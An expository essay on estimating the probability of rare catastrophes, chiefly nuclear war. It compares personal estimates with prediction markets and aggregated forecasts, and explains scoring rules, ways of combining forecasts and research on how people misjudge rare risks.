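# Estimating rare catastrophes: personal judgement and aggregated forecasts

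## Rare catastrophes, probability estimates and aggregated forecasts

Someone who wants to know how likely a nuclear war is this year can make their own estimate from the news and some knowledge of history, or look up a probability published by a betting exchange, website or research group. Most published figures are aggregated forecasts, which combine many people's judgements into one probability through a market price or a statistical rule. The same two methods are available for engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence, and they can give very different estimates.

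David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, estimated the risk alone, by adjusting an older number for the state of the news. In April 2026 Gross told Ghose, in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, that there had been estimates of 1% a year even after the Cold War, that matters had grown much worse since, "as you can see every time you read the newspaper", and that 2% a year was now more likely. Gross called the estimate crude.

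Published forecasts that spring were hard to compare. In March, Polymarket posted a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation by the end of 2026, according to The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market*. In May, a small market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 2% in the copy that Mantic keeps. Much of the gap probably comes from wording. The Polymarket contract, as Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31* reproduces it, included tests and accidental detonations anywhere on Earth or in space, so the 22% was not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. The Manifold market counted only deliberate use against a target.

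### What the number means

A low-probability catastrophic risk is an event that is unlikely in any given year but would do enormous harm if it happened. Researchers use different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years, while other researchers have used the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

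Small annual chances build up over time. If the chance of an event is p in every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the nuclear-policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) illustrates this with a risk of one in a thousand a year, which by this formula comes to about 5% over fifty years and 9.5% over a century. Gross's 2% a year comes to 64% over fifty years. That leaves a 36% chance of no nuclear war in that time, which is hard to reconcile with the headline's "very small", even without counting the people who would survive a war. Gross gave 35 years as humanity's expected lifetime, but this is a half-life, as Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* calls it, meaning the time by which the chance of a war having happened reaches 50%. At 2% a year, the average wait for a war is fifty years.

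A 2% probability of nuclear war in 2026 is a degree of belief. When an insurer gives the probability of a house fire, it describes a frequency, the share of many similar houses that burn in a year, but there is no such set of similar cases for a war in 2026, which will happen once or not at all. One common way to define a degree of belief is by betting. Someone who assigns an event a 2% probability should be about equally willing to buy or sell, for two cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

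A single outcome does little to test such a belief. According to Bunn, President Kennedy guessed that there was a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If an adviser had put the chance at one in a hundred, the peaceful outcome would have been only about 1.5 times as likely under the adviser's estimate as under Kennedy's (99% against 67%).

Williams and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that words work as well as numbers for expressing probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the probability of success at 30% but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean favourable odds. And in a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. Numerical estimates also influence governments. In autumn 2022, US intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50%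 chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops at Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) links the fear that followed to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them.

### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. To compute one, they need a reference class, the set of past cases they consider comparable. For nuclear war, this set is small. As the Carnegie Endowment notes, states have used nuclear weapons in only one war in eighty years, and even that case may not be comparable, because Japan did not know the bomb existed and so the United States could not use the threat of it to force a surrender.

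Forecasters can estimate a probability from a thin historical record if they adopt a rule for doing so. *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on several forecasting platforms, contains an example. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, began with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n years. Sempere counted from 1953, the model's date for the first Russian nuclear weapons, to 2022. Russia and NATO had no nuclear exchange in that period, so the rule gave 1/71, or 1.4% a year. Sempere then halved the result because, in Sempere's view, the rule tends to give estimates that are too high.

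The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and the historical record doesn't show which class is right. If the count starts in 1945 and includes Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one year of nuclear use, the same rule gives about 2.5%. Someone who thinks that only crises between nuclear-armed states are comparable has just a handful of cases.

### How to grade a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so researchers judge forecasters over many questions. They look first at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. But a forecaster who always gives the base rate can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Researchers therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning that they put most of the probability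 on what actually happens (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019, *Aggregating predictions from experts*).

A scoring rule is a formula that combines these qualities into one number, which grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both scores, and both reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is b and states p expects a Brier score of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the expected score is lowest only when p = b. The same holds for the logarithmic score.

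Samotsvety's *Nuclear Risk update October 2022* gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon of any type in Ukraine within a year, which Russia did not do. The table shows the scores for that forecast and two lower, hypothetical ones, along with the scores each would have received if Russia had used a weapon.

| Forecast | Brier, no use | Logarithmic, no use | Brier, use | Logarithmic, use |
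|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.0256 | 0.174 | 0.706 | 1.83 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

Samotsvety's score is worse than the score for 1%, but this hardly shows that 16% was a mistake. Even if the true chance had been 16%, the year would have passed without the event about five times in six. The table also shows that the Brier score barely distinguishes 1% from 0.01%, a hundredfold difference in risk, whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic score distinguishes them sharply, but mainly if the event occurs. It has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

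### Where aggregated forecasts come from

A prediction market is an exchange where a contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. If the contract costs 22 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain by buying it, and one who thinks it has a 10% chance expects to gain by selling it. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read 22 cents as a 22% chance. This reading is least reliable for unlikely events, because of the favourite-longshot bias (bets on unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced relative to bets on likely ones) and the settlement discount (part of the price reflects the wait for payment rather than the chance of the event).

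On a forecasting platform, people enter probabilities instead of trading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes how Metaculus, the best-known platform, scores its users, gives more weight to those with accurate records, and picks some of the best as Pro Forecasters. After Russia invaded Ukraine, thirteen Pro Forecasters estimated the nuclear risks of 2022. Metaculus' *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting nuclear risk in 2022* reports their median for a full-scale nuclear war as 0.35%, defining "full-scale" as the United States and Russia each launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. They gave a Russian nuclear test about 7%, and neither event happened. On Good Judgment Open, a similar public site, the question *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025) covers any detonation, including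 tests and accidents, and the crowd forecast was 28.72% in December 2025.

Other aggregates combine forecasts from a chosen panel. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose best forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Panels of superforecasters now forecast for clients and the press. Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026* announces one set of forecasts, written for *The Economist*, on matters such as US tariffs and the balance of power after the midterm elections.

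In the largest expert survey on nuclear war, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as 10 million deaths, before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. Spread evenly over the period, these come to roughly 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. All three are well under Gross's 2%, but Gross's estimate was for any nuclear war, not only one that kills 10 million people. A 2005 survey of 79 security experts was closer to Gross's estimate, with a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year, though no attack followed.

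The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) combined the panel and the survey. Its organisers had specialists and superforecasters estimate several catastrophic risks and then argue with each other for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about the long-run threat from AI. The specialists' median estimate of the probability that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8%, and the superforecasters' was 4%.

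### How the combining rule changes the answer

An aggregated forecast combines individual forecasts into one number. Francis Galton showed in 1907 that a plain average of a crowd's guesses could be more accurate than the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Statisticians have since proposed many other rules, and McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on the best one. The choice seldom matters much when forecasts lie between 30% and 70%, but at low probabilities it can change the combined estimate severalfold.

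Three forecasts of the same event might be 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.7%, their median (the middle value) is 1%, and their geometric mean is about 0.5%. Forecasters usually calculate the geometric mean by converting each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), and averaging the logarithms of those odds, called log odds. Here the log odds are −9.21, −4.60 and −2.20, and their average, −5.33, converts back to a probability of 0.48%. On the log-odds scale, 0.01% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 50%, even though 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point. In the next table, one forecast changes at a time.

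| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.48% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.75% |

The mean of a group's probability estimates for a rare catastrophe depends mostly on the highest estimate. A single extremely low estimate can pull down the geometric mean, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme either estimate is.

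An aggregated forecast depends on which answers are included and how they are combined. In March 2022 Samotsvety asked eight forecasters for the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion within a month. They split the question into steps, and their combined estimates were 0.067% for a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, 18% for a strike on London given an exchange, 25% for failing to get out beforehand and 78% for dying if the bomb fell. These multiply to about 24 in a million. The eight answers to the whole question ranged over seven orders of magnitude, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 24 in a million. With those two answers included, the same method gave 3.1 in a million. A platform's headline figure also depends on such choices. On Metaculus' question *Will a nuclear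 weapon be detonated as an act of war* by 2050, the answers of 441 forecasters had a median of 20.0% and a mean of 28.8%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues that random error pulls a plain average towards 50%, because a forecaster near zero has far more room to err upwards than downwards. It finds that the median avoids this bias. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, by contrast, recommends the plain average. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader has no idea which to trust. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is 5.5%. Much depends on whether the low forecast reflects knowledge or overconfidence, which the reader cannot tell from the forecasts alone.

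### The positions in dispute

People who have thought about how to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes give three different pieces of advice. Some recommend deference, which means adopting another source's probability in place of one's own. They think that private reading about rare events cannot produce a reliable number and that an aggregated forecast is the best one available. Others recommend keeping an independent estimate, the probability a person would give before learning what others think, and treating the aggregate as evidence rather than as a replacement. Sceptics trust neither figure, because they hold that any probability for events with almost no track record implies more knowledge than anybody has, whether it comes from one person or a thousand.

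## Why one person's reading may not yield a reliable estimate

Those who recommend deference usually start with how individuals arrive at their numbers. Gross doubled an old estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war because of newspaper reports. Most people have no better evidence, since they know about nuclear war and engineered pandemics only from what others have written or filmed. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s, mostly with everyday dangers, whose true figures they can look up.

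### What readers learn from the news

In the best-known study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed people in Eugene, Oregon, 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which of the two killed more Americans and how many times more. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group that the researchers considered representative of the town's best-informed citizens. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Across all the pairs, League members chose correctly slightly more often than students (77% against 71%), but their ratios were not reliably closer to the truth.

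In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. As a starting point, the researchers gave one group the true number of deaths from motor accidents, 50,000, and the other group the true number from electrocution, 1,000. The table shows some of the average (geometric mean) estimates that Lichtenstein and colleagues report.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, told 50,000 motor deaths | Estimate, told 1,000 electrocutions |
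|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups greatly overestimated deaths from the rarest causes and greatly underestimated deaths from the most common ones. The starting figure also affected their estimates, changing the one for botulism more than fourfold but the one for heart disease by only a fifth. This is a concern for anyone who estimates as Gross did, by adjusting a published number, because a reader who had seen 0.1% instead of 1% might have doubled the 0.1%.

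The researchers suspected that the press was partly to blame. In the local newspaper, homicide got 9.6 times as many reports as suicide and 15 times as much space, although it killed 23% fewer people. Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Students tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, by more than less dramatic causes of similar frequency. Textbooks have since repeated the claim that the news distorts people's sense of risk.

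That conclusion now looks weaker. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three studies, but only the 1978 participants overestimated those causes. The pooled data favoured the absence of such a bias by about seven to one. People's estimates matched the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than they matched news coverage.

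This is reassuring about judgements of asthma and tornadoes, but probably not of nuclear war, because few people know anyone who died in one and most of their information comes from the news. Pachur also compared only how people ranked the causes, so the reanalysis does not test whether people overestimate rare causes in general.

### How noise inflates small probabilities

Even a fair sample of the news would mislead people who made random mistakes in remembering it. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people estimate a probability by working out the share of episodes in their memory in which the event happened. They have a small chance d of misreading each episode, either counting an event that did not happen or missing one that did. If the true share is p, they rightly count the event in (1 − d)p of the episodes and wrongly count it in d(1 − p), so their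 average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out at p = 50% but not near zero, where there are many more non-events than events to misread. Suppose someone remembers 1,000 episodes, the event happened in one of them, and d is 5%. On average the person counts 0.95 events from the one real case and 49.95 from the other 999, and so judges a true 0.1% to be about 5.1%. A true 1% comes out at 5.9% and a true 0.01% at 5.01%. The average estimates for 0.1% and 0.01% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but any single estimate would typically be off its average by about 0.7 points, so the person could not tell the two risks apart even though one is ten times as large.

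Knowing about this bias does little to remove it, because the correction is sensitive to small errors in d. Someone whose estimate is 5.1%, and who believes their d is 5%, can solve the formula for p and get 0.11%. If d is really 4.5%, the answer is 0.66%, about six times as high. Noise also makes it risky to build an estimate by adding up scenarios. In the model, separate estimates for n mutually exclusive scenarios add up to (n − 1)d more, on average, than the estimate for the whole. If d is 5%, a reader who adds up estimates for five ways a nuclear war could start gets a total that is, on average, 20 percentage points above their estimate for nuclear war as a whole.

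The evidence for the model comes from 83 people's judgements about Irish weather. Costello and Watts used their estimates of how likely a random day was to be cloudy, cold, cloudy and cold, cloudy or cold, and so on. Many answers broke the rules of probability, and people often judged two kinds of weather together to be more likely than one of them alone. But if you add the probabilities of "cloudy" and "cold", then subtract those of "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold", the result should be zero, and the model predicts that the effects of noise cancel too. Across all the answers, the result averaged 0.66 on a hundred-point scale. This is good evidence that noise explains much of the bias in such judgements, but the study covered ordinary kinds of weather, so it is not evidence about events with a probability of 0.1%.

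The 1978 death estimates show that the model cannot hold with one fixed d. If students had misread 5% of cases, they would have estimated around ten million botulism deaths a year among some 205 million Americans, but they estimated a few hundred at most. People do seem to make large errors when they answer in percentages. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) cites a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was 0.04%. Estimates of catastrophic risk are usually percentages too, so the teenagers' answers may be the closer comparison.

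Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the main rival to the noise model, the Bayesian Sampler, in which people recall a sample of cases and combine it with a prior expectation. With the simplest prior, this is Laplace's rule of succession again, so someone who recalls 18 cases without the event answers 1/20, or 5%. The average estimate has the same form as in the noise model, so a reader has the same problem under either model. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) also predicts that people overestimate small probabilities, and finds that close to zero the main cause is the pull away from the end of the scale.

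### What an uneventful life teaches

Personal experience can have the opposite effect. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw only two unmarked buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for real money. In one problem the choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

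Most students in the second group had seen too few outcomes. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. This is normal in small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance, about 392 of them will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it more than twice. Nuclear war would be a more extreme case. If the risk were 1% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one.

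Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that sampling error explains nearly the whole effect. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked for probability estimates, which closely matched what each student had seen (the median correlation was 0.97). On this account, there was little wrong with the students' judgement, but they had drawn unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, contend that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters less for someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe, who can't collect a few thousand more observations. Even the accurate students were typically off by six percentage points, far more than most estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

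The same person can overestimate a small probability and still act as though it were smaller than it is. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose a hundred times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. In the second half, the students also estimated the probability of the large loss on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, well above the rate of about 16% they had seen, but they still took the gamble 80% of the time. In a field study, the same researchers found that right after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously.

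Insurance fits the pattern in the button experiments, which are mainly about what people do, whereas the noise model is mainly about the numbers they state. *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2023) combined 38 studies of unlikely losses, such as flood damage. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss, although anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than all of it. People offered more when the researchers told them the probability. The amounts also varied with national culture and with how the researchers collected the answers, so the 87% does not measure belief alone.

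People cannot tell whether their own estimate is too high or too low. Following alarming news can raise a reader's estimate while a peaceful life lowers it, and the resulting number doesn't show which influence was stronger. The laboratory evidence is not closely comparable to nuclear war, though. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20% as rare, and the smallest they used was 2.5%.

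### When the published number is very small

A reader could try to avoid all this by taking a probability from a scientific paper. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes that the paper's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

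The paper gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, and the reader judges that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the reader's probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The reader's probability should therefore be about a thousand times the published one, with almost all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake.

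The chance that a paper is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began running in 2000, physicists had put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the published risk.

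The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays had struck for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When they corrected for this, they got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that there is a danger, so the formula needs a separate figure for the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

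The more extreme an estimate is, the more the possibility of error matters. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the probability of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth was below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the overall probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹⁸. That is still far too small to worry about, but it is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

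Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it. But when a paper puts the risk at one in a billion, it can raise the estimate a great deal and hardly lower it. They also explain that scientists can reduce this problem by finding several arguments that do not share assumptions. If three arguments each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. The later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used roughly this approach.

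A reader who corrects a paper's risk estimate has to guess P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the paper's argument fails, and the result depends mostly on that guess. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability is for the collider. If it were one in a million in their example instead of one in a thousand, the correction would only double the published risk.

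The correction also has little effect on the probabilities that people usually give for nuclear war. If a study's estimate is 1% a year, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 5%, the reader's estimate should be 1.4%. The correction matters more for estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as Samotsvety's 24 in a million for dying in a nuclear attack on London within a month. If a reader thought there was a 5% chance that those steps missed something important, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand, their estimate would rise to 73 in a million.

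### Allison in 2004 and Tegmark in 2022

Some well-known people have published personal estimates of catastrophe that can now be compared with what happened. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within the next decade was "more likely than not", but none occurred. In October 2022, while Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Tegmark published an essay called *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*, and no global nuclear war followed.

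Groups gave lower estimates at the time. The security experts surveyed in 2005 gave a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, well under Allison's figure, even though he was counting only terrorist attacks on one country. In the same month as Tegmark's essay, Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Tegmark's estimate of one in six, or 16.7%, was almost the same, but it was for a global war. If such a war were to start with a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, the two estimates would be consistent only if nearly every such strike led to global war. The professional forecasters at Metaculus had earlier put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in 2022 at 0.35%.

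The outcomes are only weak evidence that the individuals were wrong and the groups were right. Suppose Allison meant a 55% chance of an attack within the decade. That left a 45% chance of no attack, whereas an estimate of 20% left an 80% chance. After the decade passed without an attack, a reader who had found the two estimates equally believable in 2004 should have given the lower one a probability of 64%. The same calculation for Tegmark's one in six, against a rival estimate of 1%, raises the rival's probability only from 50% to 54%.

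The wording of both forecasts also makes them hard to grade. Allison's applied only to "the current path", and governments spent much of the following decade removing weapons-grade uranium from research reactors and tightening security, so Allison could say that the path had changed. Tegmark wrote "imminent" without giving a date, so there is no point at which his forecast would clearly have failed.

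We could learn more from a longer list of such estimates. If ten people had each given better-than-even odds to a different, unrelated catastrophe and none had happened, their estimates would have implied a chance of less than one in a thousand of that outcome. But whoever draws up the list is likely to remember the famous alarms and forget the people who said 2%, which is the same kind of selection that the sceptics complain of in the news. Allison's and Tegmark's estimates illustrate that a prominent, well-informed person can publish a high number and learn almost nothing about its accuracy from what happens next.

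### Whether training helps

Training can improve people's forecasts on ordinary questions. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in the first three years of the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, forecasters who took a training course of an hour or less had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters. The course covered base rates, updating on new evidence, and common biases. But most of the questions were about political events that might well happen within months. A better average Brier score is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events, because the score barely differs between one low forecast and another.

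Base rates help most when there are many past cases. They would have corrected the students' estimates for botulism, because the government publishes the number of deaths every year. For nuclear war, they at least keep a reader from starting at 5% merely because the event comes easily to mind, but they don't settle which reference class to use.

Another suggestion is to ask about frequencies, such as on how many of 100 days it would rain, instead of probabilities. Costello and Watts review studies in which this reduced the share of people making a common error, judging two things together more likely than one of them alone, from over 80% to between 20% and 40%. In the weather study whose data they used, the frequency wording made little difference. None of these studies involved very rare events, and it is not obvious how someone would picture a 0.5% chance of nuclear war next year as a frequency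 out of 100.

In the nearest thing to a direct test on rare events, again from 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that vivid, memorable and heavily publicised causes of death tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. The warned students did no better than students who had no warning. Stroke kills about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the unwarned students put the ratio at 106 and the warned students put it at 135. In a follow-up, the researchers showed new students the earlier wrong answers and asked them to improve on them. The new answers were closer to the truth 53.8% of the time with the warning and 52.4% of the time without it.

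That experiment tested only a warning, so a course with practice and feedback might still work for rare events. Nobody seems to have shown that it does, and showing it would take many questions, because a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1% will usually both see nothing happen. If each event had a 1% chance of happening, it would take about 300 unrelated questions for the chance of seeing no events at all to fall below 5%.

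## The case for adopting the aggregated forecast

Different people make different mistakes when they estimate the risk of nuclear war, and some of those mistakes cancel in an average. A reader who adopts the average can therefore expect to be closer to the truth than one who picks a single person's number, even if nobody is good at estimating the risk. People who recommend deference see no reason to make an exception for the reader's own estimate.

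### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and three people put it at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. These estimates are so far apart that it makes sense to measure their errors in powers of ten. The first is one power of ten too low, the second is one too high, and the third is two too high. The squares of these errors are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.00. On the same scale, the mean of the three estimates is 0.46%. That is two-thirds of a power of ten too high, so its squared error is 0.44. The gap between 2.00 and 0.44 equals the spread of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean:

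crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the estimates

0.44 = 2.00 − 1.56

The equation holds for any estimates and any true value. Each person's error is the distance from their estimate to the group's mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth. When you square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel, because the distances above the mean balance the distances below it. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the crowd's squared error. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), it also holds for a family of other error measures called Bregman divergences.

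A reader who picked one of the three estimates at random would typically be wrong by a factor of about 26, whereas the average is wrong by a factor of less than five. But the equation does not guarantee that a crowd's average is more accurate than most of its members' estimates. For example, the ordinary mean of these three estimates, 3.7%, is further from 0.1% than two of them are.

In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) compared the average forecast with the individual forecasts in almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts from a survey of professional economists. The average was more accurate than every economist in less than 2% of cases, and more accurate than most of them in less than 70%. They conclude that crowds do not deserve their reputation. But these figures are compatible with deferring to the average, because a reader has to choose whom to believe before the answer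 is known, and the economists who beat the average on one question may not beat it on the next.

### Errors that everyone shares

The equation does not prove that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate, because a change that increases the spread can also raise the average individual error. If the person who said 1% had said 10%, the spread would have risen from 1.56 to 2.00, but the average individual error would have risen from 2.00 to 3.00, and the crowd's error from 0.44 to 1.00. In the economists' forecasts, crowds that disagreed more tended to have larger errors. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a similar criticism of a related theorem on group problem-solving, and argues that people who use it to praise diversity overlook the need for ability.

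Averaging also does not remove an error that everyone makes. Suppose all three people tripled their estimates because of the same alarming film, to 0.03%, 3% and 30%. The spread would still be 1.56, but the crowd's squared error would be 1.31, about three times as large as before. The students who greatly overestimated deaths from botulism in 1978 shared an error of this kind, since their figures were already group averages.

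Page gives a formula that separates these effects. If n people make estimates, the expected squared error of their average is

B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n,

where B is their average bias, V is the average variance of their estimates, and C is the average covariance between pairs of them, which measures how far their random errors go in the same direction. Suppose that B is 0.5, V is 1 and C is 0.3, again in powers of ten. The expected squared error is 1.25 for one person, 0.62 for ten people and 0.55 for a million, so the first ten provide nearly all of the benefit. If the random errors were independent, a million people would get it down to 0.25, but no further, because that part is bias.

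### Why traders might correct the price

In a prediction market, people who know better than the crowd can make money by correcting it. In *Prediction Market FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election. It costs 30 cents when Nate Silver, a well-known election forecaster, puts the chance at 90%. If Silver is usually more accurate than the market, anyone can profit by buying the contract. Their purchases push up the price, and the contract remains worth buying until it reaches 90 cents. A market should therefore not stay less accurate than a well-known public source for long.

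Alexander argues that you should trust a market price over your own opinion unless you can reliably tell when the price is wrong, in which case you can get rich. The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War* makes the same point about financial markets: "If you have a better system you should be very rich by now". Traders also have to decide which experts to believe, and they lose money if they choose badly.

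The same incentive makes prices hard to manipulate. Alexander tested this on a market about whether its platform's founder would face a felony charge, spending $200 of play money to raise the probability from 5% to 95%. Other traders brought it back to 5% within an hour. There is also some evidence that markets are accurate. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted them, wrote in 2007 that they had been at least as accurate as the alternative in every known field comparison. In one, orange juice futures prices improved on the US National Weather Service's forecasts.

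Prediction markets depend on traders being able to win enough money to make correcting a wrong price worthwhile. Alexander found a small exchange where traders were only 75% sure that humans would not reach Mars by 2024. Correcting the price would have meant tying up $100 for a year to make about $33, so nobody did. On PredictIt, the price was biased towards Republicans for years because no one could bet more than $850.

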